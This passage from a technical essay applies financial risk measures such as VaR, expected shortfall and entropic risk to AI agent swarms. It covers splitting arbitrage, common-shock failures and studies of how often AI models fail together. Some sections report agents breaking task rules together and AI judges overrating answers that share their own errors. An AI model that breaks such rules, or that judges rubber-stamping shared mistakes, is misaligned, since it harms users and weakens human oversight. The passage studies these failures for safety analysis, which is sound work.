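The splits that hide tail risk from VaR divide up the outcomes, so that a different component causes the catastrophe each time. Splitting this way does not lower the total under the entropic measure. If ten components each lose the full 20 million with probability 0.1%, and never on the same occasion, each has an entropic risk of about 13.1 and the total is about 131. VaR, however, is positively homogeneous, so dividing a loss into ten equal parts leaves the sum of the VaRs unchanged.

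The entropic measure also works well when the components' losses are independent. The average of exp(γ(L₁ + L₂)) is then the product of the averages of exp(γL₁) and exp(γL₂), so the entropic risks add up exactly to the entropic risk of the whole. In the fraud example, 0.62 is far too low because the ten copies share a weakness. It would be the correct entropic risk of the system if the fraudster had to trick each copy separately, with independent chances of success.

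### Which measures are free of arbitrage

Wang works out how far splitting can reduce measured risk in general. Ψ(L) is the lowest total measured risk that splitting the loss L into finitely many parts can reach or approach. Ψ equals the risk measure ρ for every loss exactly when ρ is subadditive.

Wang's theorem shows that if a convex risk measure ρ depends only on the loss distribution, Ψ is the largest coherent measure that never exceeds ρ. The gap between ρ and Ψ is therefore finite for every loss, and it is zero for every loss only if ρ is coherent.

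For the entropic measure, Ψ is the average loss. The average is coherent and never exceeds the entropic risk. No larger coherent measure fits underneath, because if a coherent measure ρ′ never exceeds Entγ, then

$$\rho'(L)=n\,\rho'(L/n)\;\le\; n\,\mathrm{Ent}_\gamma(L/n),$$

and the right-hand side falls to the average loss as n grows. Splitting can therefore remove everything that the entropic measure adds to the average, but nothing more.

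Distortion risk measures, which include both VaR and ES, are weighted averages of VaR across levels. Wang also shows that the gap for such a measure is finite for every loss if and only if the measure never falls below the average loss. VaR doesn't meet this condition because it can fall below the average.

Righi and Moresco, by contrast, classify the entropic measure as free of regulatory arbitrage. The two results are consistent, because they define a split differently. Wang writes L = L₁ + … + Lₙ and compares ρ(L) with the sum of the separate risks. Righi and Moresco write

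$$L=\mu_1L_1+\dots+\mu_nL_n,\qquad \mu_1+\dots+\mu_n=1,$$

and compare ρ(L) with the weighted average μ₁ρ(L₁) + … + μₙρ(Lₙ). By convexity, this average can't be lower than ρ(L), so under their definition no convex measure allows arbitrage.

In the fraud example, ten equal parts would each have a weight of one tenth, and the entropic risk of each would be calculated from the full loss, Lᵢ = 20, rather than from a tenth of it, 2. Each part would have an entropic risk of 15.4, so their weighted average would also be 15.4.

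A weighted average suits an investor who divides a fixed sum between several funds. But a test of one of the ten spending agents measures the 2 million dollars that agent can lose, and the losses of the ten agents add up. Wang's definition therefore fits component testing better, and under it convexity alone isn't enough.

### What a coherent threshold guarantees

Even a coherent measure bounds the whole only by the sum of the component risks, and a per-component threshold does not fix that sum. If n components each meet the same threshold t, the guarantee is

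$$\rho(L)\;\le\;\rho(L_1)+\dots+\rho(L_n)\;\le\; n\,t.$$

Suppose five components each cause a catastrophe of size 1 with probability 0.2%. At level 0.99 each has an ES of 0.2, so all five meet a threshold of 0.2. If no two ever fail together, the system causes a catastrophe with probability 1% and its ES is 1, which is five times the threshold. If all five always fail together, the system loses 5 with probability 0.2%, and its ES is again 1.

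*Expected Shortfall* explains that a portfolio's risk equals the sum of its parts' risks only when the same events can trigger all of them. The example shows that for ES the two can also be equal when failures never coincide. If a system does harm on at most 1% of occasions, its ES at level 0.99 is 100 times its average loss, and averages always add up. For very rare failures, ES therefore shares a weakness of the average, in that it has the same value for five separate catastrophes as for one five times as large. Raising the level to 0.999 restores the distinction, since ES is then 1 if the five components never fail together and 5 if they always do.

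With fifty such components, the two cases differ even at level 0.99. The system's ES is 1 if the components never fail together, but 10, or fifty times the threshold, if they always do. Tasche notes that, in general, the ES of comonotonic losses, which always rise and fall together, exactly equals the sum of their separate ES values. That sum is therefore the tightest upper bound on the system's ES that can be given from the separate values alone.

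To keep the system's ES at or below T, a developer has to give the components risk budgets that add up to no more than T. With five equal budgets and T = 0.2, each component's ES may be at most 0.04, so its probability of catastrophe may be at most 0.04%. With a hundred equal budgets, the maximum probability is 0.002%. In a talk on the theory he developed with Artzner and two others, David Heath objected that VaR does not let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities this way.

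A threshold on ES still guarantees more than the same threshold on VaR. ES is never lower than VaR, so if n components each have an ES of at most t at level 0.99, the probability that the total loss exceeds n·t is at most 1%, however the losses depend on one another. If only their VaRs are at most t, that probability can be as high as n × 1%. Tasche describes ES as the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the loss distribution and never falls below VaR. Among measures that testers can calculate from the loss distribution, ES is therefore the least strict replacement for VaR that keeps the probability guarantee and still adds up.

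The sum of the components' separate risks can greatly overstate the system's risk when components rarely fail together. A developer who can test the whole system may instead measure its ES directly and calculate each component's contribution. A component's contribution is its average loss in the system's worst 1% of outcomes, at least when losses vary continuously, and the contributions add up to the system's ES. Tasche proves that a positively homogeneous and sufficiently smooth risk measure is subadditive exactly when no component's contribution can exceed its separate risk.

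*Capital allocation for cash-subadditive risk measures* notes that when a measure is convex but not coherent, it may be impossible to divide the whole risk without assigning some part more than its separate risk. For example, the ten spending agents together have an entropic risk of 15.4, so at least one agent must be assigned 1.54 or more, although its separate risk is only 0.062.

### Objections to coherent measures

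Some critics object to positive homogeneity because a limit that scales with size can fail to restrain a reckless investor. Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, consider traders with limited liability, who keep their gains but can lose no more than their job and reputation. Suppose that a position costs nothing, gains 1 with probability 99.9% and loses 5 with probability 0.1%. A tenth of its worst 1% of outcomes are losses of 5 and the rest are gains of 1, so its ES at level 0.99 is

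$$0.1\times 5-0.9\times 1=-0.4.$$

A trader who takes 1,000 such positions on the same outcome has an ES of −400, which looks even safer, but has a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. Armstrong and Brigo call such an opportunity a ρ-arbitrage. They prove that, if traders can buy any quantity at a constant price, a coherent limit fails to restrain a limited-liability trader exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage.

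How often this happens depends on the market. If returns are normally distributed, an ES limit at 0.99 fails only when investors can earn an extra return of at least 2.665 standard deviations, which is unrealistic over a year or less. In some standard models of option markets, the limit fails at every level. Armstrong and Brigo also found that, for options on the S&P 500 share index, whether the limit failed depended heavily on the probability model. Under some plausible fat-tailed models, it failed even when it covered only a very small share of the worst outcomes.

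Herdegen and Khan (2020), in *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures*, identify a related problem for investors who maximise their expected return. They compare it with the arbitrage that Wang studied, in which a firm escapes a risk limit by splitting its position. In the problem they describe, the firm escapes the limit by choosing a suitable portfolio.

For AI safety, the objection applies only if gains can offset harms, for example if a developer counts the money an agent saves on ordinary days against the damage it does on a disastrous one. When losses are never negative, ES is zero only if there is no harm at all, and increasing the harm tenfold increases ES tenfold, so a large enough system exceeds any limit on ES.

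Armstrong and Brigo recommend convex measures without positive homogeneity, or limits on expected utility that penalise large losses more than proportionally. They prove that, in a simple type of market, such utility limits fail only if it is possible to make money without risk. But this remedy conflicts with the need to resist splitting. Liebrich and Svindland, following Tsanakas, note that a firm subject to such a convex measure can gain by splitting itself endlessly, unless splitting has a cost. Setting up a subsidiary is expensive, whereas another copy of an agent may need little more than computing power. A regulator could avoid the conflict by applying the convex measure only to the loss of the whole system and a coherent measure to the components.

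*Diversification, protection of liability holders and regulatory arbitrage* (Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić, 2018) raises another objection, from the point of view of a company's creditors. Creditors lose money when the company defaults but gain nothing extra when it has a surplus, so the size of the surplus should not affect whether the company passes a capital test. In a test based on ES, it can. If the position above gained only 0.1 in good outcomes, its ES would be 0.41 and it would fail a test that requires an ES of at most zero. With a gain of 1 it passes, though its possible losses are the same.

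A VaR test satisfies the principle because it depends only on how often the company defaults. Koch-Medina and colleagues prove that the only coherent tests that satisfy the principle are simple stress tests, which a company passes if it does not default in any of a chosen set of scenarios, whatever happens in the others. If the set covers every scenario, a company passes only if it can never default.

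They also point out that when the exchange rate varies between outcomes, a company can pass an ES test in one currency and fail it in another, which can't happen with a VaR test for default. Measuring harm from AI raises a similar problem if, for example, the dollar cost of a data leak depends on what else has gone wrong. But VaR avoids the problem only because the test depends on whether a company defaults at all, which is the same in every currency. VaR would keep this advantage in a test based on whether anyone died, but not in one based on whether losses exceed one million dollars.

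Their paper also describes expected tail loss, which replaces every gain with zero before calculating the ES so that a surplus can't offset a loss. This measure is still monotone, positively homogeneous and subadditive. It isn't cash invariant, but cash invariance has no clear counterpart for irreversible harm. Expected tail loss equals ES when losses are never negative. Koch-Medina and colleagues also suggest that their results may expose a weakness in the standard model, which doesn't account for the possibility that a company's surplus benefits its creditors or society.

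Critics of subadditivity worry that it may give merged companies too much credit for diversification. Desmedt and Walhin (2008), in *On the Subadditivity of Tail Value at Risk*, tested this concern for ES, which they call tail value-at-risk, across a wide range of loss distributions and dependence patterns. In their examples, ES gave credit for diversification only when appropriate. In practice, however, ES is harder than VaR to check against data.

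### What survives splitting

The table applies five risk measures to a loss of 20 that occurs with probability 1%. VaR and ES use level 0.995, the entropic measure uses γ = 1, and the spectral measure is the average of the ES and the expected loss. The third column gives the lowest total risk that splitting the loss among components can reach or approach when no component's loss can be negative.

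| Measure | Risk of the whole | Lowest total after splitting | Does the sum of component risks bound the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 20 | 0 | No, except at a weaker level |
| ES | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Spectral | 10.1 | 10.1 | Yes |
| Entropic | 15.4 | 0.2 | Not in general, though it equals the whole for independent losses |
| Expected loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | Yes, and it equals the whole, but it doesn't distinguish rare catastrophes from frequent small losses |

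## What does a shared cause of failure do to the tail?

If components keep the same individual failure rates but share a cause of failure, the system fails less often but does more harm each time. The average harm and the results of testing each component separately stay the same. Expected shortfall (ES) rises with the size of the joint failure, while value-at-risk (VaR) can fall to zero. Adding more copies of an agent does not reduce the risk from a cause that all the copies share.

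A common shock is one event that makes many components fail at once. Nagaraj and Lee's examples include a model update that degrades the judgement of every coding agent, a poisoned software package that they all install, and a new pattern of illness that every copy of a medical triage assistant misjudges. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents that share a base model and fail on the same inputs. This weakness comes from the system's design, so it exists even if the agents never exchange a message.

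### One thousand agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one unit of harm on a given day. The expected total harm is 0.1 units a day.

If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one is

$$1-0.9999^{1000}\approx 9.5\%.$$

The probability of three or more failures on one day is about 0.015%, and the probability of four or more is about 0.0004%. The total harm therefore has a VaR of 3 and an ES of about 3.04 at level 0.9999.

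If the agents always fail together, the probability of any failure is only 0.01%, but when one fails, all 1,000 fail. The total is zero with probability 0.9999, so its VaR at that level is 0. Every agent fails on the worst 0.01% of days, so the ES is 1,000.

In both cases each agent has a VaR of 0 and an ES of 1, so the VaRs add up to 0 and the ESs to 1,000. The sum of the ESs exactly equals the ES of the total loss when the agents fail together, but it is more than 300 times too high when they fail independently.

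Real swarms are probably somewhere in between. In the table's model, part of each agent's failure probability comes from a common shock that makes all 1,000 agents fail, and the rest comes from independent faults.

| Share due to the common shock | Probability of at least one failure | Probability that all fail | VaR at 0.9999 | ES at 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.5% | practically zero | 3 | 3 |
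| 1% | 9.4% | 0.0001% | 3 | 13 |
| 10% | 8.6% | 0.001% | 3 | 103 |
| 50% | 4.9% | 0.005% | 2 | 501 |
| 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 | 1,000 |

A common shock that accounts for 1% of each agent's failures more than quadruples the ES and leaves the VaR unchanged. Such a shock would happen about once in 2,700 years of daily operation, and almost every failure the company observed would be isolated.

### How harm grows with the number of failures

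Whether it is worse for agents to fail together depends on how the harm grows with the number of failures. If every agent holds the password to the same database, one leak exposes everything and further leaks add little. Independent agents are then far more dangerous, because at least one of them leaks the password on 9.5% of days, compared with 0.01% for agents that fail together.

Now suppose the agents make payments, and staff can reverse up to ten wrong payments a day before the money is gone. The probability of more than ten failures in a day, too many for staff to reverse, is below one in a billion billion if the agents fail independently, but 1 in 10,000 if they fail together.

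The general rule is simple. Let h(k) be the harm from k failures on the same day, with h(0) = 0, and let N be the number of failures. If the harm per failure, h(k)/k, never falls as k increases, then h(k) is at most k/1000 times h(1000). Averaging over N gives

$$E[h(N)] \;\le\; \frac{E[N]}{1000}\,h(1000) \;=\; 0.0001\,h(1000).$$

The right-hand side is the average harm when all the agents fail together, so no other pattern of failures has a higher average. If the harm per failure never rises with k, the inequality reverses and failing together gives the lowest average. When harm is proportional to the number of failures, the pattern affects the tail but not the average.

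A shared weakness is therefore most worrying where recovery depends on the other agents, or the people who supervise them, still working. If any one agent can cause the whole catastrophe, correlated failures make the system safer than independent failures would, provided each agent's failure rate is the same in both cases.

### A common shock does not average out

Nagaraj and Lee prove a general result for large swarms. They write the harm that agent k causes as

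$$L_k = a_k M B + \xi_k.$$

B equals 1 if the common shock happens, with probability p_sys, and 0 otherwise. M is the size of the shock, and a_k measures how strongly it affects agent k. The last term, ξ_k, is harm from agent k's own faults. The ξ_k are independent of one another and of the shock, and share a distribution with mean μ and finite variance. The theorem also assumes that the average of the a_k tends to 1 as the swarm grows, and that p_sys is at most 1−p.

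Let L̄ₙ be the average harm per agent in a swarm of n agents. Then

$$\mathrm{ES}_p(\bar L_n)\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{M\,p_{\mathrm{sys}}}{1-p}+\mu \qquad\text{as } n\to\infty.$$

The expected harm per agent is M·p_sys + μ. With M = 100, p_sys = 0.1% and p = 0.99, the shock adds 10 to the ES but only 0.1 to the expected harm. Without a common shock, the ES tends to μ as the swarm grows, so the average harm in a large swarm has almost no tail.

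The proof uses the law of large numbers. In a large swarm, the agents' own faults average out to about μ, so the average harm is close to M + μ if the shock happens and to μ if it doesn't. The ES of the average harm must then be close to the ES of this two-valued loss, because two losses that differ by δ on average can't differ in ES by more than δ/(1−p). In the example, the shock happens in a tenth of the worst 1% of outcomes, so the ES of the two-valued loss is 0.1 × 100 + μ = 10 + μ.

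Nagaraj and Lee check the formula by simulation with M = 1, μ = 0.15, a 3% probability of the shock and level 0.95. The formula gives an ES of 0.75, compared with an expected harm of 0.18. The simulated ES for large swarms settles at 0.752.

Unlike ES, the VaR of the average harm at level 0.99 tends to μ as the number of agents grows, even with a 0.1% shock, just as it would without one. The theorem also concerns harm per agent, so it understates how growth affects total harm. If a company doubles a large swarm, the ES per agent barely changes, but the ES of the total harm roughly doubles.

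A developer who wants to know whether a second model reduces the tail risk needs to measure the ES at level 0.999 rather than 0.99. With one model, the worst 0.1% of outcomes all include the shock, so the ES at level 0.999 is 100 + μ. Suppose the company moves half of its agents to a second model, which has its own independent shock of the same size and probability. Each shock then affects only half the swarm, so the average harm rises by 50 on about 0.2% of occasions. The shocks' contribution to the ES at level 0.999 falls from 100 to about 50. At level 0.99 it stays at 10, because both shocks fit inside the worst 1% of outcomes.

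Nagaraj and Lee extend the theorem to irreversible harm. In one example, an agent does irreversible harm of size 1 with probability 1% in normal conditions and 50% during a shock, which has probability 3%. If the shock can reach every agent, the ES of the average harm at level 0.95 tends to 0.304. If it can reach only half of them, the limit is 0.157. Releasing a model update to a few agents at a time can limit the share that a bad update reaches. Removing the agents' ability to take the irreversible action also reduces the harm. Reviewing actions afterwards does not help, but this follows from the assumption that review comes too late.

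All the parameter values in the paper are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee regard calibration as largely unsolved, because an operator may have seen at most one swarm-wide failure in the system's history. They recommend assuming different values and checking how much the result changes. In the example with M = 100 and level 0.99, if an operator knows only that the shock's probability is between 0.01% and 1%, the shock could add anywhere from 1 to 100 to the ES. The theorem shows that a common shock puts a lower bound on the ES, but the size of that bound is unknown for any real swarm.

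### One-factor models of loan losses

The theorem descends from models of bank lending, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge. A bank with thousands of small loans has little to fear from the bad luck of any one borrower, but a recession can make many borrowers default together. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, represents the financial health of borrower i as

$$X_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,Y+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i.$$

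Y is a common factor, such as the state of the economy, and Z_i is borrower i's own luck. Y and all the Z_i are independent standard normal variables. Borrower i defaults if X_i falls below a threshold, which Vasicek sets so that each borrower defaults with probability q. The parameter ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' financial health. In a swarm, Y might describe how unusual the day's inputs are for the model all the agents share.

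For any given value of Y, defaults are independent, and each has probability

$$q(Y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(q)-\sqrt{\rho}\,Y}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In a large portfolio, the share of loans that default is therefore close to q(Y), and only the common factor remains uncertain. As ρ approaches 0, the share is always close to q. As ρ approaches 1, either every borrower defaults, with probability q, or none does. These are the two extremes of the 1,000-agent example.

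Between the extremes, losses have a much fatter tail than a normal distribution. Vasicek considers borrowers who each default with probability 1% and whose correlation is 0.4. To cover its losses with probability 99.9%, a bank that lends to them needs enough capital for a loss 11.0 standard deviations above the mean, where about 32% of the loans default. If losses were normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, the bank would only need to cover a loss 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, where less than 10% of the loans default.

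Gordy (2002) points out in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules* that the VaR of such a portfolio rises and then falls as correlation increases. The table applies Vasicek's formula to a very large swarm in which each agent fails with probability 0.1%.

| Correlation ρ | Share of the swarm that fails, VaR at 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 1.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% |
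| 0.8 | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0% |

Between ρ = 0.6 and ρ = 1, the VaR improves while the probability of losing the whole swarm grows. A developer who used this VaR to compare designs could prefer 1,000 identical agents to 1,000 moderately different ones. ES, by contrast, never falls as ρ increases. At level 0.99, it rises from 0.1% of the swarm when failures are independent to 10% when they always coincide.

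Nagaraj and Lee use the same kind of model to simulate customer-service agents. A single agent has a tail risk of $2,245. In a swarm of 256 agents, the tail risk per agent falls to $153 if the agents are independent, but only to $782 if they share a model. Pooling still reduces risk in the shared case because it removes the part that comes from each agent's own faults.

### When separate limits do add up

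Gordy's main question is when a regulator can set the capital for each loan by looking at that loan alone, which is close to the question that developers of modular AI systems face. He shows that setting capital loan by loan works for VaR under two conditions: a single common factor must cause all the correlation between borrowers, and no loan may make up more than a tiny share of the portfolio.

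Under these conditions, the capital for each loan is its expected loss when the common factor is at its level-p value, a state so bad that the probability of a worse one is only 1−p. In one of Gordy's examples, a borrower defaults with probability 2% in a recession, 1% in ordinary times and 0.4% in an expansion. A recession has probability one quarter, and the average default probability is 1.1%. At a strict level such as 0.99, the bank would base its capital on the 2% recession rate. These capital charges add up to the VaR of a large portfolio. Gordy proves a similar result for ES, with each loan's capital set to its average loss over all states at least as bad as the level-p state.

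This suggests a better way to test components separately. A developer could measure each agent's failure rate when whatever the agents share is in a bad state, such as during a coordinated attack or on a type of input that the base model handles badly, rather than under average conditions. If one factor causes all the correlation, the developer can add up the results to estimate the swarm's risk in that state without testing the whole swarm.

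Both conditions are hard to meet, however. Gordy calls the single-factor assumption empirically untenable even for banks, since the American and European economies do not always decline together. When there are two factors, the right capital charge for a loan depends on what else the bank holds. A swarm may depend on a base model, a cloud provider and a payment service that can fail on different days. The calculation also fails if a group of agents shares a further weakness, unless that group is a trivial part of the swarm.

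A pipeline of five components also fails the condition on size, because each component makes up a large share of the system. Even a few hundred components may not be enough when failures are rare. Gordy calculates the VaR at level 0.995 for loans that each default with probability 0.06%. It is 0.72% of the portfolio's value for 200 loans but 0.36% in the limit of infinitely many. A developer who applied the large-swarm formula to 200 components that fail as rarely could therefore underestimate the VaR by half. This error is roughly proportional to 1/n for large portfolios, so Gordy can correct for it by adding a simple term. He finds no similarly simple correction for a second common factor.

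### VaR when nobody knows the dependence

A developer who has tested every component but doesn't know how their failures coincide can only calculate a range for the system's VaR. Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues (2014), in *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, calculate such ranges for losses with the heavy-tailed distribution

$$P(L_i>x)=(1+x)^{-2}, \qquad x\ge 0.$$

At level 0.999, each loss has a VaR of about 30.6 and an ES of about 62.2. The table shows what these individual values imply for the total.

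| Number of losses | Lowest possible VaR | VaR if comonotonic | Highest possible VaR | Highest possible ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31 | 245 | 465 | 498 |
| 56 | 53 | 1,715 | 3,454 | 3,486 |

Losses are comonotonic when they are all increasing functions of one common factor. The VaR of their total then equals the sum of their separate VaRs, which is 245 for the eight losses here. According to Embrechts and colleagues, banks often reported this sum as an upper bound for losses from fraud, errors and similar causes, and then deducted 10% to 30% for diversification. That would leave about 170 to 220, although the true VaR could be as high as 465.

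Losses that rise and fall together are not the worst case. Suppose a system of two components has 1,000 equally likely runs. Each component loses 30 in one run, 10 in another and nothing in the rest. At level 0.999, VaR is the second-largest loss and ES is the largest, so each component has a VaR of 10 and an ES of 30.

| How the losses coincide | Total losses in the two bad runs | VaR at 0.999 | ES at 0.999 |
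|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with 30, and 10 with 10 | 60 and 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 30 with 10, and 10 with 30 | 40 and 40 | 40 | 40 |

The comonotonic arrangement puts as much loss as possible into the single worst run. This maximises ES, which can never exceed the sum of the components' ESs. But it leaves a smaller total loss in the other bad run, and VaR depends on that run. VaR is largest when the components have their bad runs at the same time, but one component's largest loss coincides with a more moderate loss in another, so that the total is nearly the same in every bad run.

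With many components, the totals in the tail can be almost equal, so the smallest is close to the average. This is why the highest possible VaR for 56 losses is within 1% of the highest possible ES. In such cases, the sum of the separate ESs is also close to the tightest bound on the VaR.

For the 1,000 agents, the VaR at level 0.9999 can lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1,000, depending on how failures coincide. If all the agents fail together, the VaR is 0. Suppose instead that 999 fail together and one, chosen at random each time, keeps working. Each agent still fails on 1 day in 10,000 if these joint failures have a probability of 0.1/999, or about 0.01001%. Because that is just over 0.01%, the VaR is 999. The two systems are almost equally dangerous, and their ESs are 1,000 and 999.

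Knowing the overall correlation between losses may not narrow the range of possible VaR much. Embrechts and colleagues note that VaR can reach its highest possible value even if the losses are uncorrelated or only mildly correlated, because that value depends only on how the losses combine in the tail. Components can behave almost independently on ordinary days and still have their largest losses on the same day. A limit on the variance of the total loss can narrow the range considerably, but setting one requires data on the whole system.

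## How often do AI models fail together?

AI models fail on the same cases much more often than they would if their errors were independent, even when different companies built the models. In the largest direct measurement, 67 models all missed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems. Almost all the evidence comes from benchmark questions and simulations, where failures are common and harmless. It shows that models share causes of failure, but it doesn't measure how likely a single cause is to make many models fail at once in a working system.

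### The co-failure rate

The co-failure rate β is the share of cases in which every model in a group is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) explains why β limits a system that puts one question to several models and picks one of their answers, whether by majority vote or by choosing the model it trusts most. The system must be wrong whenever all the models are, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β. The same reasoning applies when several models check a risky action before it goes ahead, because none of them objects if they all miss the danger.

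Researchers more often report how strongly the errors of two models are correlated. Chen proves that such pairwise correlations can't determine β for three or more models. Suppose models A, B and C answer four equally likely questions. The table shows which models are wrong on each question in two cases.

| Question | Wrong models if they never all fail | Wrong models if they sometimes all fail |
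|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both columns, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them. Independent models would also be wrong together on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But β is 0 in one column and 25% in the other, and it would be 12.5% if the three models were fully independent. So a developer who has tested every pair of models still has to count how often the whole group fails.

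### Sixty-seven models on the same problems

Chen made that count using 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. All 67 models answered 330 of the problems, and all were wrong on the same 17, so β was 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model was wrong on 16.4% of the problems, and on about a third of those, the other 66 models were all wrong too.

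Some overlap is expected, since hard problems are hard for most AI models. To see how much the pairwise correlations could explain, Chen used a one-factor model, like Vasicek's model of loan defaults, in which a common factor affects every AI model's chance of being right. It predicted a β of 2.1%, and a more flexible version with a separate correlation for each pair predicted 2.3%. The observed β was about 2.5 times the one-factor prediction (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4).

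An earlier version of Chen's analysis put this ratio at 32 because it used the wrong correlation. The one-factor model needs the correlation between the continuous variables that determine success or failure, like the borrowers' financial health in Vasicek's model. Chen had used the correlation between the right-or-wrong results, which is lower because each result reduces a continuous variable to two values. That correlation was 0.53 and gave a predicted β of 0.16%, whereas the correct value of 0.78 gave 2.1%. A developer who made the same mistake and relied on the prediction instead of counting would have underestimated β by a factor of 32.

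Chen attributes the remaining excess to a common shock. Suppose that a share π of problems defeats every model, and that on the rest each model is wrong independently with probability α₀. For a group of m models,

$$\beta(m)=\pi+(1-\pi)\,\alpha_0^{\,m}.$$

As the group grows, β falls only as far as π. The one-factor model predicts that β falls to zero if the correlation is below 1, because a large enough group will always include a model that gets the answer right. The gap between observed and predicted β should therefore be wider in larger groups. When Chen drew random groups from the 67 models, the ratio of observed to predicted β rose from 1.0 for pairs to 2.5 for the full set. Pairwise data may thus be adequate for a system with two models but misleading for one with dozens.

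The table gives the results for all the main tests. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Models | Cases with every model wrong | β (95% interval) | Observed β ÷ one-factor prediction (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) | 2.5 (1.7–3.4) |
| MATH-Hard | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) | 8.3 (4.5–16) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) | 3.1 (1.5–6.2) |
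| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (at most 3%) | – |
| GPQA, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) | – |

Models failed together slightly less often on MATH-Hard than on MATH-500 (β was slightly lower). The ratio for MATH-Hard still reached 8.3 because the pairwise correlation was also lower, which reduced the prediction. With the same correlation as on MATH-500, the ratio would have been 3.3.

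The models failed together more often when they had no list of answers to choose from. With a list, there was no GPQA question that every model missed, but when Chen asked the same questions without the options, there were 10 out of 79. With a list, some model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, they would all miss about once in three million tries. Agents that write code or handle insurance claims don't usually choose from a list, so the free-response result is probably more relevant to them.

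However, that result depends on the grading. Five AI judges decided by majority whether each free-response answer was correct. If Chen had required all five to mark an answer correct, every model would have been wrong on 19 questions instead of 10. If one had been enough, the number would have been 3.

An error in the official answers would also look like a co-failure, because every model that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong. Chen reduced this risk in the programming test by keeping only problems whose accepted reference solution passed the grader. Chen also left out versions of models that reason at length before answering. Adding a model to a group can lower β but never raise it, so a group that included stronger models might have a much lower β on these problems, though its models could still fail together on harder ones.

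### Models that give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. It used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

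Matching mistakes are especially dangerous when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it approved wrong answers that it would have given too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total). Independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. In half of these errors, the judges labelled something a contradiction when it wasn't.

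The title refers to a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence as n correlated ones:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With n = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the result is about 2.2. However many judges with the same correlation a developer adds, the number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten other AI judges were worth 3.5 independent ones, so even a unanimous verdict from all ten was much weaker evidence than it appeared. Both estimates use only pairwise correlations, so they show how much evidence a typical vote provides but not how often all the judges are wrong.

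Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to see the effect of shared judgements on a larger scale. Each of 20 firms picked one of 20 models at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them independently at random. Because the firms used the same job description, they may have been right to reject some of the same people.

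### Agents that break rules together

Most agents carry out tasks instead of answering exam questions. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents on retail and financial tasks with fixed rules, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code, not an AI judge, decided whether each agent had broken a rule. In every pair, the first agent ran Mistral Small 24B and passed its work to the second, which ran the same model, a smaller one from the same company or one from Google. Each pairing was tested on 6,000 tasks.

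| Second agent's model | It fails when the first agent fails | It fails when the first agent succeeds | Both fail, as a share of tasks with any failure | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92% | 1.4% | 90% | 784 |
| Smaller model, same company | 97% | 21% | 74% | 131 |
| Model from another company | 87% | 6% | 79% | 107 |

When the same model filled both roles, both agents failed on 36% of all tasks. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 15%.

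The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails, divided by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. It is a fairer comparison here than the share of joint failures because the smaller model failed more often overall, including on many tasks where the first agent succeeded. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the odds ratio substantially, but choosing one from a different company did not reliably change it further.

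When agents work in sequence, the second may fail because the first gave it bad work. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found the same pattern when agents worked on a task without seeing each other's output. When at least one of two copies of the same model failed a task, both did about 83% of the time. The main limitation is that the models were small and failed on more than a third of tasks. The experiment also used only one substitute model from each company, and a substitute can differ in ability as well as in the kinds of mistakes it makes.

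Failures to follow safety rules may be less uniform across models than ordinary mistakes. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two older open models that could use tools. Llama 3.1 often broke rules even under ordinary conditions, while Mistral 7B followed them then but often broke them when the situation was ambiguous or complex. Both models did badly in the complex cases, and Llama 3.1 attempted to break rules in 82% of them. Two models are too few to show a general pattern.

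### Traders that receive the same information

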